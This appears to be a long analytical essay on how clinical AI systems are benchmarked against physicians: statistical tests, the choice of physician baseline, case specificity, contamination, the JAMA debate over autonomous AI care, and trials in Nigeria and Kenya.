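Differences in percentage scores often look more decisive than they are. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested Doctorina, an AI system that interviews patients, on 150 simulated consultations. Doctorina named the intended diagnosis in 82.0 percent of them, compared with 78.7 percent for the general-purpose model Kimi K3. The two differed on 29 cases, with only Doctorina correct in 17 and only Kimi correct in 12 (p = 0.46). In the comparison with Claude Opus 5, only Doctorina was correct in 23 cases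 and only Claude in 11. The published interval for Doctorina's lead over Claude, 0.7 to 15.3 points, narrowly excludes zero, but an exact test that treats each of those 34 cases as a coin toss gives p = 0.06, so the evidence for a difference is borderline.

These comparisons are between AI systems. The arithmetic is the same for a physician, but the result means something different. Anyone who wants to use Kimi K3 can get the same system that Doctorina was compared with, whereas a patient almost never gets the physician from the study. The paired test treats the items as a sample and the physician as fixed, so a very small p-value shows only that the model is better than Dr. A on items like these.

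When several physicians take part, it is better to calculate each physician's gap to the model and then analyse those gaps, allowing for the fact that the physicians all answered the same items. If ten physicians each answer the same 100 items, entering all 1,000 pairs of answers in one paired test would treat the ten physicians as 1,000.

### The average, the best or the majority?

"Better than physicians" can also mean better than the average physician in a group, the best one, or the group's majority vote. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another on the same data.

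The review *Artificial intelligence for the detection and classification of occupational pneumoconioses* describes a lung disease comparison in which an image-reading model scored 95.40 percent and three radiologists scored 86.21, 93.10 and 96.55 percent. The model was 3.4 points above the radiologists' average and 1.15 points below the best of them. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 87, so if the test had 87 cases, the best radiologist beat the model by one case.

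The average is the natural baseline for the care a typical patient would get from a typical doctor in the group. It is also the only one of the three that the variance formula describes.

The best physician's score is partly due to luck. If 20 physicians all have a true score of 78 percent and each answers a different random set of 100 items, the top score will typically be about 86 percent. Larger panels produce higher top scores even when their members are no better, so the 41 percent scored by the best of Microsoft's 21 physicians isn't comparable with the top score in a panel of three. To test whether a model beats an outstanding doctor, researchers should choose the doctor using one set of items and compare the two on another.

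A majority vote usually beats its average member. If three physicians are each right 78 percent of the time on yes-or-no items and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two of them are right with probability

0.78³ + 3 × 0.78² × 0.22 = 0.876.

If five physicians each scored 78 percent on yes-or-no questions and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would score 93 percent. In practice, almost all physicians miss some of the same questions, and if they made all the same mistakes, the vote would still score 78. A model that scores 85 would clearly beat these physicians individually but might lose to a vote of three. Voting is also harder to use outside yes-or-no questions, since three doctors can give three different diagnoses.

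The vote needs an independent answer key, because voters who help to set the key score higher against it, as PubMedQA's annotators did. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* measured this advantage with seven experts who looked for prolonged seizures in recordings of brain activity. Reviewer 1 found 75 percent of the eight cases that the majority had labelled as seizures. When the researchers excluded Reviewer 1's vote from the majority, five cases were labelled as seizures, and Reviewer 1 found 60 percent of them.

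Measured against the full majority, individual experts found between 12.5 and 100 percent of the seizures, though these percentages are imprecise because there were so few seizures. The algorithm found 87.5 percent, which put it at the 80th percentile of the experts, but it was only at the 25th percentile for correctly ruling seizures out. In a single-reader study, the algorithm could have looked excellent or mediocre depending on the expert and the measure used.

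### What one physician is good for

One physician is enough to settle some questions. If one physician can answer an item from the information given, the item is answerable. If one physician shows that a drug dose in the answer key would be dangerous, the key needs correcting, whatever other doctors would have answered. If one physician outscores a model by too much for luck to explain, the claim that the model beats every doctor is false.

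Finding errors in answer keys is probably the best use of one physician's time. MedCalc-Bench, for example, has 11,000 questions that ask for a standard medical score, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, based on a patient note. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) defines the right answer as the one a conscientious physician would give for that note and question. One physician can work out the scores for a random sample of notes without seeing the key, then investigate every mismatch. The physician may have made the mistake, so a second physician should confirm that the key is wrong before anyone changes it.

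Even if the physician checks 60 random keys and finds nothing wrong, up to about 5 percent of all the keys could still be faulty (3 / 60, a standard rule of thumb for zero findings). This limit is about the items, so checking more of them without finding a fault would lower it, but it still depends on the physician noticing the faults.

One physician can also explain errors. A model may miss a diagnosis because it overlooked a laboratory value, relied on an outdated guideline or misread an ambiguous question, and a careful clinician can often tell which. This produces a list of possible problems with examples, but it doesn't show how often doctors or models make each kind of mistake.

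One physician can test the procedure before a larger study, to check whether the instructions make sense, whether the software locks answers properly and how long the items take. The physicians in Microsoft's study averaged 11.8 minutes per case. At that rate, 100 cases would take almost 20 hours, and it helps to know this before recruiting 20 specialists. The pilot physician's answers should stay out of the baseline, because the instructions may change and the physician has already seen the items.

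### Two small panels

Nkansah and colleagues' study shows how much a panel of eight physicians can add to a comparison with just one. Five specialists and three residents, all working in Poland, spent about six hours in one room questioning simulated patients by text. They had no reference works, and an observer watched for rule violations. The physicians named the intended diagnosis in 57.0 percent of cases, 25 percentage points less than Doctorina (95 percent interval for the difference, 17.7 to 32.7).

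Each physician saw only 30 of the 150 cases. Ninety cases had two physicians and 60 had one, and every case counted equally in the average. The two physicians who shared no cases therefore each determined 20 percent of the physicians' score, or 40 percent together, while the other six each determined 10 percent.

The interval comes from resampling cases while keeping the physicians fixed, as Nkansah and colleagues acknowledge, so it applies only to those eight physicians. The gaps between Doctorina and individual physicians ranged from 6.7 to 46.7 points. With 30 cases each, chance alone would typically spread eight equally good physicians over about 30 points, so much of that range could reflect luck rather than skill.

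The range also allows a rough estimate of a wider interval. For eight values, the range is typically 2.85 times the standard deviation, so the standard deviation here is about 14 points. Dividing by the square root of 8 and multiplying by 2.4 gives a margin of about 12 points, so the lead over similar physicians would be somewhere between 13 and 37 points. Doctorina also beat all eight physicians, which would have a probability of 1 in 256 if a typical physician were as good as Doctorina.

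So eight readers are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for a gap this large, but the study has other problems. Employees of the company behind Doctorina ran it, the graders could see whether an answer came from a physician or the product, and the researchers recruited physicians through professional contacts rather than at random. The lead also halved, to 12.3 points, when physicians got credit for including any diagnosis that the case authors accepted as reasonable. More readers would have narrowed the interval around 25 points, but they wouldn't have shown whether the graders were fair.

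The second panel is older, and its models are long out of date. Avnat (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*, compared GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus with "six human medical experts" on 100 questions about medical statistics, such as how often a disease causes a given symptom. The humans averaged 82.3 percent, Claude 64.3 and GPT-4 55.8. According to the methods section, only two of the six experts were physicians, and the other four were medical students in their clinical years.

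The six people's scores had a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Since they all answered the same questions, differences in question difficulty can't explain this spread. With an item spread of 25 points, chance alone would produce a spread of about 2.9, so there is no sign of a true difference between them. But six people are too few to rule one out, and a true spread of 6 points, like the estimate from CORA, would also fit these scores.

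Avnat reports a p-value below 0.001 for the humans' lead over Claude. A comparison of 100 human answers with 100 model answers would give a p-value nearer 0.005, so the calculation probably counted several people's answers to each question as separate evidence. The humans very likely did beat Claude on these questions. But collecting six answers to one question about heart failure doesn't increase the number of questions, so the item term in the formula doesn't shrink.

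A large panel can also give a precise estimate for the wrong group. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), 300 medical students answered 1,737 psychiatry questions, with six students on each question. Under the assumptions used above, the standard error would be less than one point. The paper rightly calls the result a medical-student reference, because adding more students would not make it a baseline for psychiatrists.

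### What a study has to report

Readers cannot tell which physicians a baseline represents unless the study describes them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers chemical and biological tests, but its requirements for human baselines apply to medicine almost unchanged.

Its criteria include the number of experts and each expert's field and level of education or experience. For full marks, the report must also describe recruitment and anything about it that could bias the sample, such as taking all the experts from one research group. For example, a medical study should replace "eight physicians" with a description such as "five specialists and three second-year residents, recruited through the researchers' professional contacts".

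STREAM also asks researchers to report the human scores with a measure of uncertainty, and to describe every important difference between the humans' test and the model's. For example, the physicians may have answered only questions in their own field, or a random subset, while the model answered everything. Shortening the physicians' test does little harm to the comparison if the researchers choose the subset at random and also report the model's score on it.

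Finally, the report must state how long participants had and what resources they could use. For full marks, it must also state how long they actually spent and how the researchers motivated them. These details matter because bored or rushed participants produce a low baseline, which makes the model look better than it is. In STREAM's invented example, experts earn 200 dollars an hour plus bonuses for high scores, and 14 of 15 rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher.

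A medical study should also state whether its interval covers only the physicians who took part or others like them, as Hillis and Schartz ask. It should publish a table with one anonymous row for every answer, giving the physician, the item and the score. This takes almost no work once the data exist. With enough of these tables, researchers planning a new study could replace the 6-point guess with a measured reader variance for their own specialty.

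## From a test score to a claim about clinical competence

With enough physicians and items, a study can show that a model outscores similar physicians on similar questions. Headlines often go further and call the model the better doctor. That is a claim about clinical competence, the ability to work out what is wrong with one patient after another and to treat them well. Getting there from a test score takes five premises:

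1. The items represent the work that doctors do.
2. Answering in the test's format takes the same skill as doing the work.
3. The test conditions let physicians show that skill.
4. The physicians who took part stand for the profession.
5. The same score means the same thing for a person and a model.

If one of these fails, the model may still be the better doctor, but the score is no longer good evidence for it.

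### Why a handful of cases is not enough

In the 1970s the psychologist Arthur Elstein, with Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka, watched physicians work through simulated cases, looking for a general skill of medical problem solving, but found little evidence of one. A physician's performance on one case poorly predicted their performance on the next, with correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Medical educators call this case specificity. The usual explanation is that diagnosis depends heavily on knowing the particular disease, so a doctor who handles a heart attack well may miss an underactive thyroid.

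Examiners deal with case specificity by using many cases. They measure the result as reliability, the correlation they would expect between people's scores on two equally long tests made up of different cases. If *r* is the average correlation between two single cases, a test of *k* cases has

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Examiners commonly want at least 0.8 before a test decides anyone's career.

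| Correlation between two cases | Reliability with 1 case | With 6 cases | With 20 cases | Cases needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 10 |

Each short multiple-choice question carries less information, so a test needs more of them. In the CORA experiment, the physicians' scores on 16 questions had a standard deviation of about 13 points. True differences between the physicians would alone have produced a standard deviation of about 6. That implies a reliability of about 0.21 (6² / 13²), and reaching 0.8 would take roughly 240 questions. This rough estimate explains why licensing exams are so long.

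A test needs less reliability to estimate a group's average than to tell individual physicians apart, but a model is a single test-taker. GPT-4's median of 92 percent in the trial by Goh and colleagues came from six cases, and a model that does well on those may do badly on a case involving another disease.

Even thousands of test questions can misrepresent medicine if they come from the wrong source. *MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on questions from several public collections. The model answered 95.6 percent correctly in one and 16.4 percent in another, so the score depends largely on the choice of collection. Ordinary practice differs from these collections too. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a Kenyan trial of a language model, about 60 percent of patients had a fever or an infection, and the median consultation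 lasted 11 minutes.

A doctor who recognises rare diseases will not necessarily manage common ones well, because performance varies from case to case (case specificity). This weakens one argument for preferring hard cases in tests. Common complaints also call for restraint, because most of these patients need few tests or none. A set of rare diseases, where something is always seriously wrong, barely penalises a habit of suggesting one more test.

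### Miller's four levels

In 1990 the medical educator George Miller described four levels at which an examiner can assess a doctor. The doctor *knows* the facts, *knows how* to apply them to a case on paper, *shows how* in a staged encounter, and *does* it in daily practice. Examiners can place tests of language models on the same scale.

| Level | Evidence about a physician | Evidence about a model |
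|---|---|---|
| Knows | Factual exam questions | The same questions |
| Knows how | Written cases | The same cases |
| Shows how | Interviewing and examining an actor who plays a patient | Interviewing the actor by text |
| Does | Observed work and results with real patients | Supervised work and results with real patients |

Most of the physician baselines discussed so far belong to the lower two levels. Microsoft's diagnostic test sits slightly higher because the reader has to decide what to ask, but a language model with a case file answers the questions.

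A physician with the same written score as a model has also spent years treating patients under supervision, and teachers and licensing boards have seen the results. For the model, the written score may be most of the evidence of its clinical competence.

Some medical work, however, is done in writing. A doctor who reviews a colleague's notes and suggests what else might be wrong is doing something very close to a "knows how" test. In the *Science* study of emergency diagnoses, o1 and two physicians did much the same, working from the same records. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to the phrase "emergency room decisions" in a press release, because the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis and nobody managed a patient.

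Other experts quoted there agreed that the study was strong but narrow in scope. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon at the University of Edinburgh, thought such systems were starting to look useful for second opinions, but noted that a good list of possible diagnoses doesn't by itself improve care. Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist, listed what the test left out, including examining the patient and comforting frightened relatives. Arjun Manrai of Harvard Medical School, one of the study's researchers, told NPR that none of them thought the findings supported replacing doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*. His colleague Adam Rodman stressed that the model had coped with messy records from a real emergency department, which is an advance on tidy exam questions.

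### Conditions that hide skill, and conditions that flatter it

Access to references and time limits affect how much of their skill physicians can show, and so, less obviously, does the format of most tests, which ask for one final answer from a fixed text. A doctor in practice can go back to the patient, phone a colleague or wait a day to see whether a fever settles. Knowing when it is safe to wait is part of the job, but it earns no credit on a test that rewards naming the disease at once. In the Boston clinic where Google's AMIE interviewed patients, Brodeur and colleagues took the final diagnosis from charts eight weeks after the visit. By then, later tests and the course of the illness could have settled questions that a sensible doctor had left open.

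The model can't wait either, but the restriction may still put the physician at a greater disadvantage, because the physician gives up a way of working that the model never had.

Physicians can also perform better in a quiet room with no patients waiting than they usually do at work. Miller distinguishes what people can do ("shows how") from what they usually do ("does"). A hospital deciding whether to introduce a model should care more about what physicians usually do, but most physician baselines are closer to measuring what they can do.

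### Which profession?

Even a panel large enough for the statistics may represent the wrong doctors. The two physicians in the *Science* emergency study were internists, and specialists in emergency medicine might have done better at triage. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, quoted by the Science Media Centre, argued that results from Boston cases reveal little about a 78-year-old with a head injury in London. He leads a project to build a European medical model, so he has an interest in the point. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield added that an average doesn't show which patients a model fails. The model's errors might be concentrated among old people or those who speak little English.

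However, a decision about a particular clinic requires a baseline for whoever would otherwise see the patient, who may not be a physician, rather than for the whole profession. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. In Kenya, patients often see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma instead. A model could improve care there even if it does worse than a Boston specialist. But beating the specialist on American cases wouldn't guarantee good advice about malaria.

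### When equal scores mean different things

When a physician answers a test question correctly, an examiner can usually infer that the physician knows something that will be useful with the next patient. A model's correct answer supports the same inference only if the model reached it in a way that would also work for that patient.

The clearest exception is prior exposure. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the items and gets a share *a* of the rest right. Then

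score = *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*.

If a model scores 90 percent on a test after memorising 40 percent of the items, it got only 83 percent of the other items right (50 / 60). A physician who scored 86 percent on both the memorised and the new items would have beaten it on the new ones. Researchers can look for signs that a model has already seen the test cases by comparing its scores on cases published before and after its training data ends. Carneiro notes that the *Science* researchers did this and found no significant difference. He considers contamination unlikely but thinks only a prospective study could rule it out.

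A model can also exploit the way people write questions. The correct option is often the longest, because the writer has qualified it carefully. A cat scratch mentioned in a written case is usually a clue to the diagnosis, while a real patient may have a cat scratch and an unrelated fever. Human test-takers learn these patterns too, but a model's training data contains far more exam questions than any of them has seen.

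*MedPAIR* examined whether models and people use the same information. Thirty-six physician trainees (medical students or above, so not a physician baseline) answered exam-style questions about patients and marked each sentence of the case as highly relevant, slightly relevant or irrelevant. Hao and colleagues kept only the markings of trainees who had answered correctly, and took a majority vote for each sentence. For three open models, they used software that estimates which sentences most influenced an answer. For GPT-4o, they asked the model which sentences mattered. Llama-70B matched the trainees best, at 65.9 percent, compared with 47.7 percent for GPT-4o.

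Hao and colleagues then deleted every sentence that the trainees had not considered highly relevant and asked the models again. Between 1.6 and 18.5 percent of previously correct answers became wrong, depending on the model and the question set. For GPT-4o the range was 2.1 to 6.5 percent. They call this share the spurious rate, reasoning that a model that needs the deleted sentences was relying on something a person would ignore.

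That reading is plausible for the higher rates but doubtful for the lower ones. Models sometimes change their answers when asked the same question twice, and research that Hao and colleagues cite found that accuracy shifted by up to 10 percent between identical runs. Asking each question twice without deleting anything would have shown how many answers change even when the question doesn't. The 65.9 percent match is also hard to judge without knowing how well the trainees agreed with one another.

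Deleting the sentences helped more often than it hurt. GPT-4o's score across the 1,300 questions rose from about 61 to 73 percent. (These figures are calculated from its scores on the four collections. The paper gives the first as 39.3 percent, which appears to be the share GPT-4o got wrong.) But people who knew the right answer had chosen which sentences to keep, so the shortened case was a hint. *MedPAIR* is therefore fair evidence that models of that generation gave different weight to the details of a case than trainees did, but much weaker evidence that the models reached correct answers for the wrong reasons.

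Physicians' scores can understate what they know, because a wrong answer doesn't always come from a lack of knowledge. The *MedPAIR* trainees gave 6,224 answers, or about 173 each, and took an average of 3.3 minutes per question, including the time spent marking the sentences. That comes to more than nine hours per person, and anyone might misread a question after working that long. Physicians may also overlook a laboratory value in a display unlike the one they use at work, or stop thinking earlier than they would with a patient, since a wrong answer in a study harms nobody.

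Researchers can estimate such lapses by including a few items that any physician should get right. If physicians miss 5 percent of these, carelessness probably also makes them miss about 5 percent of the other items they could have answered correctly, and a score of 70 would be about 74 without it (70 / 0.95). Researchers can also randomize the order of items for each physician and compare early answers with late ones, or offer a randomly chosen half of the group a bonus for accuracy.

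Patients benefit from a right diagnosis however the doctor or the model reached it, so the method matters little if the test items are new and come from the patients the model will actually serve. A shortcut that works on such a test will mostly work in the clinic. One that works on a public exam may not, so the less the items resemble clinical work, the more it matters how a model gets them right. Tired doctors make mistakes in hospitals too, so the comparison should include physicians' lapses during a night shift, but not lapses from boredom with an online survey.

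### The argument in *JAMA*

On August 17, 2026, *JAMA* published an opinion piece that openly used AI's test results to predict how well it would care for patients. Its four authors were the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, Khosla's son Neal, who runs an AI clinic company, and the researcher Abe Baker-Butler. They concluded that AI alone will probably provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI, in five kinds of cognitive work: taking a history, making a diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous systems to be ready for some of this work by 2030.

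epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians, lists the main results of studies published since January 2024. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while internists, who were tested on a subset of those cases, did so in 15.9 percent. In 159 simulated consultations, AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment 90 percent of the time and primary care physicians did so 37 percent of the time.

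The more surprising step is that adding a physician to a better model makes care worse. The *JAMA* authors rely on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which working together improved results when people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose a physician reviews a model's answers, corrects 40 percent of its mistakes and spoils 5 percent of its right answers. If the model is right on 80 of 100 cases, the physician corrects 8 and spoils 4, for a total of 84. If the model is right on 95, the physician corrects 2 and spoils almost 5, and the total falls to about 92. With *A* for the model's accuracy, *c* for the share of mistakes corrected and *s* for the share of right answers spoiled, review helps only if

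*c*(1 − *A*) > *sA*.

In this example the physician stops being useful once the model passes 89 percent. Emanuel makes the same point in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, saying that the better the AI is, the more likely it is that a doctor who overrules it is wrong. The CORA results are consistent with this, since physicians who saw CORA's answers scored 82.6 percent, while CORA alone scored 87.5 percent.

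This part of the argument is sound if *c* and *s* are fixed, but they can change. Physicians might learn when to overrule a model, or review only the cases where its confidence is low. More importantly, *A* has to be the model's accuracy with real patients. The studies mostly measured accuracy on written cases and simulations, as epocrates points out, so the argument still depends on the premises about items and format. Emanuel grants that few of the studies took place in real clinical situations. He says such studies are discouraged by a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment.

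### The replies

The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, rejected the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told *Wired* that some of the studies were simulations, not blinded experiments, and that others contradicted the authors (Landymore, 2026, *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*). The first complaint conflates simulation with a lack of blinding. Many studies with simulated patients are blinded and randomised, but blinding doesn't make up for the absence of real patients.

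Whyte also questioned whether carrying out a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). That is a fair objection to calling a model a better doctor, but it has less force against the *JAMA* piece, which limited its claim to five cognitive tasks. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since two of the piece's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care and the AMA's members would lose work to it.

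Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in medicine, accepted more of the argument. He agreed that AI will often beat doctors when it has "a curated set of facts", but doubted that patients can supply those facts unaided. He cited an Oxford study in which models diagnosed much less accurately when prompted by laypeople than when given the written case. Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) published in full a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who objected that those laypeople weren't patients and were describing somebody else's illness from a written scenario. One turned "the worst headache of their life" into a bad headache, whereas a person in that much pain, they argued, would have said so.

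They have a point about the Oxford study, but it also applies to their own evidence. They cite expert ratings that favoured AMIE over physicians at drawing out an actor's complaints (97 percent favourable for AMIE, 50 for physicians) and medication history (68 and 45). An actor who has memorised a consistent history may be easier to interview than a confused patient, just as a layperson with a script may be harder. The physicians also interviewed by text chat, which is normal for AMIE but not for them. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* concedes that text discards what a doctor would see and hear.

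Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence is a study of 461 real online visits. An AI system questioned each patient and recommended treatment, and a physician then saw the patient with access to the AI's advice. Judges rated the AI's recommendations above the physicians'. Because the AI gathered the facts itself, the study answers the objection about curated facts, at least for simple complaints. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses what appears to be the same study and lists its limits. The complaints were mainly respiratory and urinary, the AI's confidence was too low to make a recommendation in 21 percent of cases, and the physicians who judged the recommendations were not blinded. The judges also rated the advice rather than patient outcomes.

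Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol called the claim of superiority unproven because real-world studies are lacking. The problem predates language models, Ranji explains in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Hospitals have spent decades measuring whether doctors follow recommended steps, and have repeatedly found that doing better on these measures doesn't guarantee healthier patients. The *JAMA* researchers can fairly reply that newer models would score even higher on the same tasks, but higher scores wouldn't be better evidence about care.

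### Notes that improve while patients don't

Two African studies show how far a judgement of written work can differ from other measures of care. In both, the model advised health workers who were not physicians.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, worked with two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each of 660 patients, wrote a care plan, received a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then saw the same patient independently and provided the treatment. Later, the physician compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which was which. This comparison uses only the 491 patients who came after the correction of a software error that had always put the unassisted plan first. Three academic physicians, who had never met the patients, also compared some of the plans on paper.

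The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients. The academic reviewers preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. After the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer laboratory tests that would have come back negative for malaria, but more that would have come back negative for anaemia and urinary infection. They did not detect significantly more disease.

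One explanation is that someone reviewing a case on paper can only check whether the plan fits the notes. If the health worker never asked about a symptom, the notes look consistent without it. But missing information was only part of the problem, because when the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved only enough to close a small part of the gap between health workers and physicians.

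Using the on-site physicians as the standard also has a weakness, because a model that was better than they were would disagree with them too. The laboratory results make that explanation unlikely here. Like the academic reviewers, graders who compare a physician's written reply with a model's can see which text is better but have to guess which would have been better for the patient, so the finding matters for physician baselines in general.

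The Kenyan trial also followed the patients. Reviewers read 2,000 of its records and found an appropriate treatment plan more often when the clinical officer had the model's help (odds ratio 1.71). Yet treatment failed about equally often in both groups. The groups were unevenly spread over the 16 clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the model (95 percent interval, 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher). This could be a modest benefit or none.

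An earlier study of nearly the same tool in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, as judged by reviewers from the records. The two studies' results can both be right, because most patients in primary care recover even after an imperfect prescription.

Emanuel's side could also cite this trial. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. The clinical officers followed it fully in only 195 cases, and the experts thought their response unjustified in 716. The model might have done better without the officers, but the trial can't show that because the model never treated anyone alone.

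### Trials that could settle it

A claim about care needs a prospective trial that randomly assigns patients to different kinds of care and follows them. A trial of the claim in *JAMA* would assign one group to physicians with their usual resources, another to physicians with the model, and a third to the model alone, with a physician stepping in only at defined danger signs. The people who judge the outcomes shouldn't know which group a patient was in. The outcomes would include recovery, complications, hospital admissions, deaths, and harm from needless tests and treatment.

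Few studies so far come close to supporting a claim about clinical competence. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review that covers older kinds of AI as well as language models, includes 11 studies, only five of which reported patient outcomes. Randomised trials of chatbots that patients use directly have begun to appear, including *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

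Google is running a larger study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. According to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, it recruits consenting patients across the country and compares the AI with standard clinical practice in virtual care. It follows the Boston clinic study, in which a physician watched each of AMIE's 100 conversations live and never had to stop one. That is encouraging, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3 percent. The Boston study also had no comparison group and excluded anyone with a mental health complaint and anyone who could only take part by mobile phone.

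This gradual release from supervision resembles the way hospitals train young doctors. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration issued a discussion paper that considers assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed, Axios reports.

The main obstacle is the number of patients a trial needs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0 to 1.8 percent, a trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group, even before allowing for patients who share a clinician. The Kenyan researchers reached a similar conclusion about rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions, and decided not to extend their trial. More common outcomes can be studied with far fewer patients. If half of patients with high blood pressure have it under control, a trial needs only about 390 per group to detect a rise to 60 percent. Patients don't feel high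 blood pressure, but lowering it prevents strokes, so it is a much better guide to their health than a reviewer's opinion of the notes.
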